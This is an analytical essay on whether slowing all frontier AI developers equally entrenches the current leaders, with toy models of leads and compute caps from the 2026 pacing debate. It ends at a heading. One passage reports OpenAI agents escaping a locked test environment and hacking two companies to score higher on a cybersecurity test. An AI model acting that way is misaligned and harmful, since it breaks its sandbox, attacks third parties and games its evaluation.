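# Does slowing all frontier AI developers equally protect the firms already ahead?

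## The dispute over slowing every leading AI developer at once

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026, the heads of the largest frontier developers, more than a thousand of their employees and a group of American state lawmakers called for ways to slow these companies together. The simplest way would be an *equal slowdown*, a rule that sets the same limit on how fast each developer it covers can advance. Supporters say no company would lose its place under such a rule, while critics suspect it would keep the current leaders in front.

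### The companies and their compute

*Compute* is the processing power that a developer uses to train, test and run AI models. The developer uses some of it to make models more capable, through large training runs and many smaller experiments that help researchers decide what to try next. It uses some to run finished models for paying customers. Many of the same chips can do either job, so the developer always has to trade revenue now against faster progress later.

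The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train and that its developer recoups much of that in the few months after release, before the model falls behind the frontier and competition cuts the margin. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading companies and points out that they give away the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. If both are right, much of a frontier developer's income depends on a lead of a few months, and a rule that lengthened or shortened that lead even slightly would shift a great deal of money.

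Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, headed by Elon Musk) as the four biggest companies in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race at that time. Much of the suspicion about equal slowdowns starts from Anthropic's lead, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also the most prominent advocate of slowing down.

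AI models now do much of the work of building AI models. In four years, they went from barely writing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Researchers call the use of AI models to build more capable AI models *recursive self-improvement*. In its full form, a system would develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June that the field had not reached that point, as Felstead (2026) noted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. By September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry.

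Most supporters of a slowdown want one because they fear this loop could produce results faster than anyone can understand or control them. The loop also affects competition, because the developer with the best model may have the best help in building the next one, so its lead could grow without any outside cause.

### How the demand for a common slowdown grew

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed it (reallyducksoup blog, 2025). The signers wanted developers to build powerful systems only when confident "that their effects will be positive", and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make such decisions (letter copied in Longterm Wiki). No leading developer paused. Amodei still thinks a pause made little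 sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and nobody could have used the extra months well.

Calls for a slowdown returned in 2026, this time from inside the AI companies. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported.

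A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints in full. Its signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, and several of them compared this to preparing for a storm or drawing up a plan in good time. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that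 the talk at rival companies was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Support varied by company. Andrew Trask counted 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit, according to thezvi. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, those are 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of employees. Hardly anyone from Musk's company seems to have signed. Support was therefore strongest at the company Karpf ranks first. This is equally consistent with the leader having the most to gain and with Anthropic, which has presented itself from the start as the careful developer, hiring people who worry about these risks.

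The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety also called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, they described coordinated initiatives as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

The present dispute centers on an essay published on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding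 with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that training would continue, with enough time between advances to make each model safe. He added that the steps need not follow strictly in that order and that some may prove much harder than others.

The heads of the other three companies answered within nine hours. "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post in which he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed working through "but the direction is correct". None of them named a limit. Altman's promise makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not by itself slow anyone. Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

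### What Amodei claims

Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His reasoning follows the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and standing to those that do not, a loss it would not have to fear under a common rule. This is why supporters want government-backed guidance that would "hold every company to the same rules at the same time", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

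A month earlier, Amodei had defended a different position in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had argued with him publicly about regulation and the concentration of power. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He said Anthropic's preferred version of "Pacing the Frontier" would hold back the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Such a rule, he wrote, "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

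It is hard to believe both statements if they describe the same rule and the same rivals. If the leader waits while its followers are unrestricted, it gives up some of its commercial advantage. Both statements can be true if they concern different competitors, so that the big companies keep their order among themselves while smaller ones outside the rule draw closer. On that reading, the promise that the order won't change applies only to the companies under the limit. Amodei accepts this in the case of China, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects under no limit would overtake them.

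### What the critics object to

Critics repeatedly use the term *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation that has come to protect established companies when it should protect the public or competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* explains the term with an example from medicine. If the makers of new drugs could design the approval process for generic copies, they could make it so costly that no generic ever reached the market. David Sacks, Adam Thierer and Dave Karpf have all attacked the calls for pacing, but they object to different things.

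Sacks was the White House adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. While still in the White House job, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a remark the Washington Examiner quotes with approval. He responded to the September essay by arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like. If they wait for the government instead, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also rejected what he took to be the conditions of a slowdown, which were an approval process that would displace product liability and a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

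The last point responds to Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rivals hold safety talks, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei asked for the waiver because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead had warned in June that the law might prevent a joint pause. But members of a cartel agree to compete less with each other, so Anthropic would have less to fear from OpenAI, whereas a captured regulator uses public authority to keep out new competitors. Sacks's own proposal, that each company just slow down, does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

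Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) paraphrases his post on the July statement, saying he found it outrageous that America's two leading labs were asking the government to promote worldwide limits on the whole sector. He worried more that a global pacing body would fail to hold back China and would leave the United States more vulnerable. The paraphrase fits what he has published under his own name, and his objection is mainly to state power, whichever company it favours. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attack a different proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence, for its "comprehensive government control over AI". The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown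 fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records that he and Neil Chilson objected to the government's intervention when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June, though they distanced themselves from Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

Karpf, a scholar of political communication, wants more government involvement. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but objects that the plan "amounts to a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and that the industry should not write its own rules, however good its leaders' intentions. He compares evaluators who work inside Anthropic without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until Enron collapsed in scandal. But the benefit he identifies comes from making every developer adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. His argument is therefore about the cost of compliance,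 and it would hold whether or not a common limit on pace preserved Anthropic's lead.

Some of these objections predict opposite outcomes for the leading firms. If Thierer is right about China, an equal slowdown would make the leaders lose their place, because developers outside it would continue at full speed. The capture charge implies that the slowdown would make the leaders safer. According to Berkowitz, Sacks made both arguments on the same day. He could be right on both if the rule kept American newcomers out but did not apply to Chinese companies. Who gains would then depend more on which developers the rule covers than on whether it slows them equally.

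### Motive and effect

Much of the public argument is about whether AI companies are sincere in calling for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June call for a pause. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Altman, on the other hand, said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York Assemblymember Alex Bores focuses on lobbying rather than essays, accusing OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

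A company's motives for backing a rule don't determine what the rule would do. A company can back a rule out of real fear and still profit from it, or back one to protect its position and lose ground because it misjudged the effects. Motives are useful mainly as a hint about what companies expect. For instance, Altman and Musk, whose companies Karpf ranks behind Anthropic, welcomed a plan that would supposedly freeze them there, which fits a little awkwardly with the simplest version of the charge. They may fear the companies further back more than the one ahead, or fear that recursive self-improvement will put the leader out of reach. Their support is also only weak evidence of what they expect, because they had agreed to a direction and not to any particular limit.

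The effect needs a measure. Call the developer with the most capable model the *leader* and a developer behind it a *follower*. *Entrenchment* is a fall in the chance that a follower or a new company overtakes the leader, compared with no rule. Suppose a follower would have a 30 percent chance of overtaking within three years if nobody intervened. A rule that cuts the chance to 20 percent entrenches the leader, and one that raises it to 40 percent does the opposite, although in both cases the leader will probably still be ahead at the end. That a leader keeps its place under a rule is therefore no proof that the rule protected it. The other terms that the question calls for are these:

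| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time lead | How many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability |
| Capability gap | The difference in capability between leader and follower on the same day |
| Resource advantage | The leader's surplus of compute, staff, data or money, which sets how fast it can move next |
| R&D compute cap | A limit on the compute a developer may spend on making models more capable, either as a share of its compute or as an absolute amount |
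| Waiting period | A time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build better ones |
| Capability ceiling | A level of capability that no developer may exceed while the rule lasts |
| Coverage threshold | The size, spending or training compute above which a rule applies to a developer |
| Spillover | Progress that a follower gains from the leader's work, by publication, imitation, hiring, distillation or theft |
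| Distillation | Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one |
| Overhang | Progress that companies could make quickly once a limit ends, because inputs built up in the meantime |

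## Three ways to measure a lead, and what an equal slowdown does to each

Amodei promised that pacing would not take away anyone's commercial advantage, but the promise is ambiguous without a measure of that advantage. The leader may be ahead in months (the time lead), in capability on a given day (the capability gap), or in the compute, staff, data and money it can put into its next model (the resource advantage). A single rule can double the time lead without changing the capability gap.

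### Months, capability and resources

Nobody can observe the time lead directly, because it depends on how fast the follower will move. Researchers usually count the months since the leader reached the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In June 2026 the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the time lead by this measure. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the lead in capability was nine points.

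Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes "calendar lag", how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from "catch-up time", the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. The two are equal only if the follower advances at the pace the leader kept. The difference can be large. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts China four to eight months behind the United States, but estimates that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms.

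A lead in months and a lead in points also need not change in proportion. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI found open-weight models three months and about 7 points behind on its capability index, and for the first months of 2026 it found them four months and 8 points behind. These are rounded averages, so the small divergence is weak evidence. A change in the speed of development would have a bigger effect. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic is developing its models twice as quickly as a year earlier. If so, a rival that stayed six months behind it throughout would now face roughly twice the capability gap.

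The size of a gap also depends on the scale. One common scale is the *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds on work that found this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, if one developer is at four hours and another is seven months ahead at eight, they will be at eight and sixteen hours seven months later. The gap will have grown from four hours to eight, but it will still be one doubling. No fact determines which of these measures of the gap is correct, but the order of the two firms and the time between them are the same on either scale.

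The size of a lead in months depends on the test used to measure it. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. These comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to see test results for internal models.

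Measuring the lead by resources can give yet another answer. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates held for another year, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third relative to OpenAI's, whatever their current models scored. Anthropic, writing about competition with China, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, so a shift in relative spending may show up in capability only later.

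### Two firms under three rules

In an example with invented numbers, the capability gap between the leader and the follower is 6 units. Each firm gains 1 unit a month, so the time lead is 6 months.

Suppose a rule halves both firms' speeds to half a unit a month. The gap stays at 6 units, but the follower now needs 12 months to cover it, so the time lead has doubled. Measured backwards, by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, the lead would rise gradually from 6 to 12 months over the rule's first year, because the follower would still be crossing ground the leader had covered at full speed. If the rule then ended and both firms went back to 1 unit a month, the follower would again be 6 months from the leader's position.

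Now suppose the rule instead delays every new model's release by 3 months. Once the first delayed models are out, the follower still matches each of the leader's new releases 6 months after it appears, and the gap is still 6 units.

A capability ceiling, by contrast, lets the follower catch up. If the ceiling is at the leader's present level, the leader has to stop while the follower keeps gaining 1 unit a month and draws level after 6 months. A higher ceiling only delays this. If it is 3 units above the leader's present level, the leader reaches it after 3 months and the follower after 9.

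| Rule, one year after it starts | Capability gap | Time lead | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 units | 6 months | Leader |
| Both speeds halved | 6 units | 12 months | Leader |
| Three-month delay on every release | 6 units | 6 months | Leader |
| Ceiling at the leader's starting level | None | None | Neither |

Real proposals do not always fit into one row. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests a minimum interval between each lab's frontier releases, lengthened a little at each step, so that "no signatory gives up much relative position". The effect depends on what the labs do while they wait. If each release brings the same improvement as before, doubling the interval halves the speed of progress and doubles the time lead. If the labs keep improving their models at full speed and include all the gains in the next release, releases become less frequent but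 bring larger improvements, and the time lead stays near 6 months.

The table leaves out resources. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a month more than the follower for as long as it is 6 units ahead. Without a rule, the leader takes 24 months to gain its next 24 units and collects an extra $2.4 billion in that time. At half speed, it takes 48 months and collects an extra $4.8 billion. The follower is 6 units behind in both cases, but at half speed the leader has accumulated twice the surplus. Under the ceiling, the extra income ends within six months, although the leader keeps whatever money and chips it already had.

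Public argument tends to confuse four outcomes that the example distinguishes. The order holds if the leader is still in front, and the gap holds if the leader is in front by the same amount. The lead grows if the distance widens, whether in units or in months. The leader is entrenched if it becomes less likely to be overtaken. Halving both speeds preserves the order and the gap, and it makes the lead grow in months but not in units. The example can't show whether the slowdown entrenches the leader, because these two firms advance without luck or mistakes, so neither could ever overtake the other, with or without the rule.

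### The neutral case

The idea that an equal slowdown costs no firm its place has an exact form. Let *x* be a firm's capability, and suppose its progress depends on how capable its models already are. Without a rule, its speed is

dx/dt = f(x).

The rule multiplies every firm's speed by the same factor *s*, for example one half:

dx/dt = s · f(x).

If we measure time on a slower clock, τ = s · t, and divide both sides by *s*, we get dx/dτ = f(x), which is the equation of the race without a rule, with τ in place of *t*. After *t* months under the rule, each firm is therefore where it would have been after s · t months without one. At half speed, for example, each firm is in month 24 where it would otherwise have been in month 12. The firms pass through the same states in the same order, only later, so whichever firm would have reached a milestone first still does.

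The argument holds even if *f* differs between firms. It also holds if the limit changes over time, as long as it changes for every firm at once. A complete pause sets *s* to zero, which stops the slow clock.

The same result holds when progress feeds on itself. Suppose capability doubles every 6 months, with the leader at 20 and the follower at 10. Without a rule, they reach 80 and 40 after one year. At half speed, they reach 40 and 20 after one year and 80 and 40 after two. Recursive self-improvement does not let the leader escape the slowdown, provided that the rule slows the feedback loop in the same proportion as everything else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislated speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which would at least target that loop. After one year at half speed, the capability gap is 20 units instead of 40, so the rule seems to have helped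 the follower, but the time lead has grown from 6 months to 12.

Some evidence suggests that a compute slowdown could work roughly like this. In a simple model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of a developer's research compute also halves the growth rate of its time horizon, so each doubling takes twice as long, as in the second row of the table. They checked one prediction on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a nearly constant relation between training compute and time horizon, with some levelling off at the top. They call the evidence limited. They also assume that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption excludes the runaway loop that worries many supporters of a slowdown, in which AI researchers need no additional chips.

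If followers are catching up, an equal slowdown delays them and keeps the leader in front for more months. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag, and suggests that diminishing returns may help weaker models catch up. Some of that extra improvement could be noise, since a model that scored unusually badly will tend to have a better successor anyway.

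Whether an equal slowdown entrenches the leader depends on whether one measures to a fixed date or to a fixed level of capability. The follower in the earlier example has a 30 percent chance of overtaking within three years, spread evenly over that time. If lucky breaks come from research, they slow down with it. At half speed, three years would then allow only eighteen months' worth of progress at the original pace, and the chance would fall to about 16 percent. The chance of overtaking before the leader reaches a given level of capability would not change. A critic who measures to a date can therefore correctly call the slowdown protective, while a supporter who measures to a capability level can correctly deny it.

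### What breaks neutrality

The derivation needs one factor *s* that applies to every firm and to everything that drives progress. The AI Futures Project writes that a compute-based slowdown "would apply to all frontier companies equally", by which it means that a government could not easily use one to punish a company it disliked. That is a real merit, but a rule can apply equally and still fail to be neutral. It can do so in at least six ways:

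- The limits may be uneven. If the leader gains 0.5 units a month and the follower 0.6, the 6-unit gap closes in 60 months.
- Some firms may be outside the rule. A follower that still gains 1 unit a month draws level with a half-speed leader in 12 months.
- Some processes may go on at full speed, such as deliveries of chips, sales, or learning from a rival's published work.
- Firms may change their effort. A follower might give up when the prize moves further away, or the leader might relax.
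- Some costs are fixed. An audit that costs $50 million a year takes 5 percent of a revenue of $1 billion and 0.5 percent of a revenue of $10 billion.
- The rule may expire and release an overhang, such as the unused compute that the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder".

Compute growth can offset part of a slowdown if the rule leaves it unslowed. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer's compute doubles every six months whatever the rule. Moving from full automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months when half of that compute goes to research. If the research share falls to a quarter, research has half the compute but about 71 percent of the speed, because the model assumes diminishing returns. A neutral slowdown by that factor would stretch the 18 months to 25.5, but in the model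 the move takes 22.1 months because the growing stock of chips makes up part of the loss.

The same growth can reverse the result of the two-firm example, where halving both speeds held the capability gap constant and doubled the time lead. In Gan's scenario for a pause between two countries, both stop advancing, so the capability gap stays fixed. If the follower broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would start from the same place with far more compute. The pause would therefore cut the time lead by more than half. The figures depend on Gan's inputs, especially how fast compute grows, but the direction of the change does not.

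A regulator who wanted only to delay development would have to correct for compute growth in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to do this for a single lab. If compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can follow its old path exactly one year behind by giving research one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Two labs need the same correction only if their compute grows at the same rate. If one lab's compute grew fourfold and the other's threefold, the slower-growing lab would need to give research one sixth. A common cap of one eighth would leave that lab more than a year behind its old path, while its rival stayed one year behind.

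A rule may also leave customers and investors moving at full speed. In Gan's model of competing labs, a commercial prize is divided according to how many months apart the labs reach the final milestone, and each month counts for a fixed amount. At the strength Gan gives this effect, a leader facing one rival would expect 61 percent of the prize with a 6-month lead and 71 percent with a 12-month lead. The follower's share would fall from 39 to 29 percent even though it was the same number of units behind. Gan chose the strength to make labs in the model race at an assumed speed, not from market data, so the percentages are only illustrative. They show how a rule that preserves the gap could still entrench the leader, if buyers who have spent a year with one supplier are harder to win over than buyers who have spent six months.

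### Which measure fits which purpose

Sales depend on both the capability gap and the time lead. Customers choosing today compare today's models, so the capability gap is decisive for them. The time lead matters to a developer deciding whether a training run will pay, because it determines how long the developer can sell the model before a rival matches it. If Dean Ball is right that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after release, doubling the time lead would be worth a great deal. Each firm would also pay for fewer training runs a year. On this measure, Amodei's promise may be too modest, since halving everyone's speed could increase the leader's commercial advantage.

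Security people mostly measure a lead in months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. It found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is six to seven months. Defenders would have more time to prepare if a slowdown also reached open-weight developers, but less warning of each new ability if it held back only closed models.

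Between countries, the relevant measure is catch-up time, because it limits how long one side can slow down alone. It is hard to estimate precisely. Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A government that relied on the average to plan a six-month slowdown alone could have been overtaken or stayed well ahead, depending on when it began.

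If the aim is to reach some decisive capability first, the size of the current lead may matter less than resources. In the pause that Gan models, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full three years. But at equal capability the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, and once it is in front it has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader restarts from behind and still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after the pause ends.

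## How evenly each kind of rule slows leader and follower

The heads of the largest developers endorsed pacing in September 2026 without saying what a developer would have to slow. Two months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still found that nobody knew what the word meant. He expected opponents to keep attacking things supporters did not want, and supporters to keep claiming benefits no actual rule would bring. Several concrete designs have since appeared. Some would slow a leader and a follower in the same proportion, while others would mainly hold back one of them.

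### The designs on offer

In his November 30 essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would have employee-like access. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the period, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the last element as a set of capability thresholds that would stop the training or deployment of models unless safety and security had improved to match. The testing regime, the waiting period and the thresholds could slow a developer directly, while the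 risk assessments and outside evaluators would mostly produce information.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also answers one of Sacks's complaints, that an approval process would displace product liability, by writing that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

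Anthropic has begun to slow itself in small ways, which Amodei calls experiments. It moved *pretraining* of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he is unhappy with progress on safety and security. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it immediately.

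The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, described four options in the summer:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models.
- Minimum shares of compute for serving customers (for example 70 percent) and for safety research whose results the company publishes (25 percent), which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
- A rule that developers may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
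- A limit on the risk that each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a 15 percent cap on the compute a company uses for capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, their colleague Lifland (2026) wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

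### Pauses and ceilings

A full pause is the most even of these rules while it lasts, because every developer's speed is zero. The AI Futures Project would enforce it by letting companies use compute only to serve customers and making them leave the rest idle. It expects some progress to continue anyway, since companies might generate training data in advance and store it, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Both probably help the leader a little more, since it tends to have more chips and engineers.

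The starting date of a pause could matter more than the leaks. A developer's capability jumps when it finishes a model. Suppose the follower is 12 units behind and about to finish a model that will gain it 6. A pause that begins the day before training ends freezes the gap at 12 units, and one that begins the day after freezes it at 6, even though the rule is the same and treats both firms alike. The effect of a proposed pause therefore depends partly on who has just finished a model and who is about to.

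A capability ceiling constrains the leader first and lets the follower catch up, as in the two-firm example. The AI Futures Project mentions a milder version that limits only the models a developer may use to do AI research. The leader could still build a model above the ceiling but could not use it to develop the next one. Once the follower reached the ceiling, both firms would have equally capable models for research. But the leader would keep its advantage in chips and staff, so the gap might shrink slowly or not at all.

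### From compute to research speed

Several of the proposed rules act on compute, so their effect on a lead depends on how much a developer slows down when it takes chips away from research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) compares a leading American lab with a Chinese one that has less compute. He estimates that when their models are equally capable, a compute advantage of about 3.5 to 1 makes the American lab's research roughly 1.9 times as fast.

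This is close to a square-root rule, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. Under that rule, a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed, and one that loses three quarters of it still works at half its previous speed. Gan's models use much the same relation. Both are assumptions or rough estimates, not measurements of what happened when a lab lost its chips.

The returns to additional chips diminish because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks. A lab with few chips tries its most promising ideas first, so additional chips go to less promising ones. Many experiments also depend on earlier results, so a lab that runs them all at once gets answers sooner but wastes some compute on questions those results would have settled.

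This is consistent with the proportional slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues found, because they changed how fast compute grows from year to year, while Parrack compares two amounts of compute at one moment.

### Share caps and absolute caps

Suppose that the leader in the two-firm example has 300,000 chips and the follower 100,000. Each uses 60 percent for capability research, which gives the leader 180,000 research chips and the follower 60,000. Leave aside anything the follower learns from the leader. If the follower gains 1 unit a month, as before, the leader now gains 1.73 units under the square-root rule, because it has three times the research compute.

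A share cap of 15 percent leaves the leader 45,000 research chips and the follower 15,000, so the leader keeps its 3 to 1 advantage. Both firms lose three quarters of their research compute and half their speed. An absolute cap of 45,000 chips has the same effect on the leader, but the follower gives up only 15,000 of its 60,000 chips and loses 13 percent of its speed. The two firms then have the same number of research chips and advance at the same rate.

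| Rule | Leader's speed (units a month) | Follower's speed | Gap after one year | Time lead after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.73 | 1.00 | 14.8 units | 14.8 months |
| Share cap of 15 percent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 10.4 units | 20.8 months |
| Absolute cap of 45,000 chips | 0.87 | 0.87 | 6.0 units | 6.9 months |

The share cap slows the leader and followers equally, whereas the absolute cap removes the leader's research advantage while the cap lasts. A company that said only that it supported "a cap on R&D compute" would not have said whether it was willing to give up that advantage.

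A share cap can still favour the leader if some research needs a fixed amount of compute. Suppose any developer needs 10,000 chips to train a competitive model. Before the cap, the leader has 170,000 chips left for experiments and the follower has 50,000, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Under the 15 percent cap, they have 35,000 and 5,000 left, a ratio of 7 to 1. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far a developer can shrink a training run and still produce a competitive model.

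Companies with few customers would also lose more. A new lab that spends 95 percent of its compute on research would have to cut that share by a factor of more than six to meet a 15 percent cap. By the square-root rule, it would keep about 40 percent of its speed, compared with 50 percent for the two established firms. The AI Futures Project's minimum share for outside customers could be even harsher, because a lab without a popular product would have to leave chips idle or cut its prices until it found enough demand. The project's minimum for published safety research would instead tend to help firms that are behind, because every competitor would get any discovery made with that compute, including one that happens to improve capability, and the firms behind would usually learn more from it.

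*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes an absolute cap on a company's total R&D compute. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make research compute more expensive for companies that use more of it, and a limit on single training runs would guard against evasion. The tax would probably narrow compute advantages even among companies that never reach the cap.

How much the leader loses depends on where the cap is. Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research spending at, say, twice China's and use the rest of its compute for safety and security. A leader with twice the follower's research compute would still be about 1.4 times as fast. If the cap were at or below what the follower already used, the leader would lose its speed advantage but keep the chips it had moved off research. In the example, it could serve customers with 255,000 chips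 to the follower's 55,000, or 4.6 to 1, up from 3 to 1 before the rule. An absolute cap can therefore equalize research while widening the leader's advantage in selling AI services, provided the leader finds enough customers.

Either kind of cap requires someone to count the chips. Larsen and Dean would have each company log all its computing jobs, classify them by whether they helped capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. In their example of a company before any cap, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities R&D and 19 percent to customers. They admit that the classification has many edge cases. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade it. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute,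 a cheating company could use 21 percent under a 15 percent cap and do research about 18 percent faster than an honest rival. That advantage is small compared with a 3-to-1 lead in chips, but it could decide which of two evenly matched companies is ahead.

### Waiting periods

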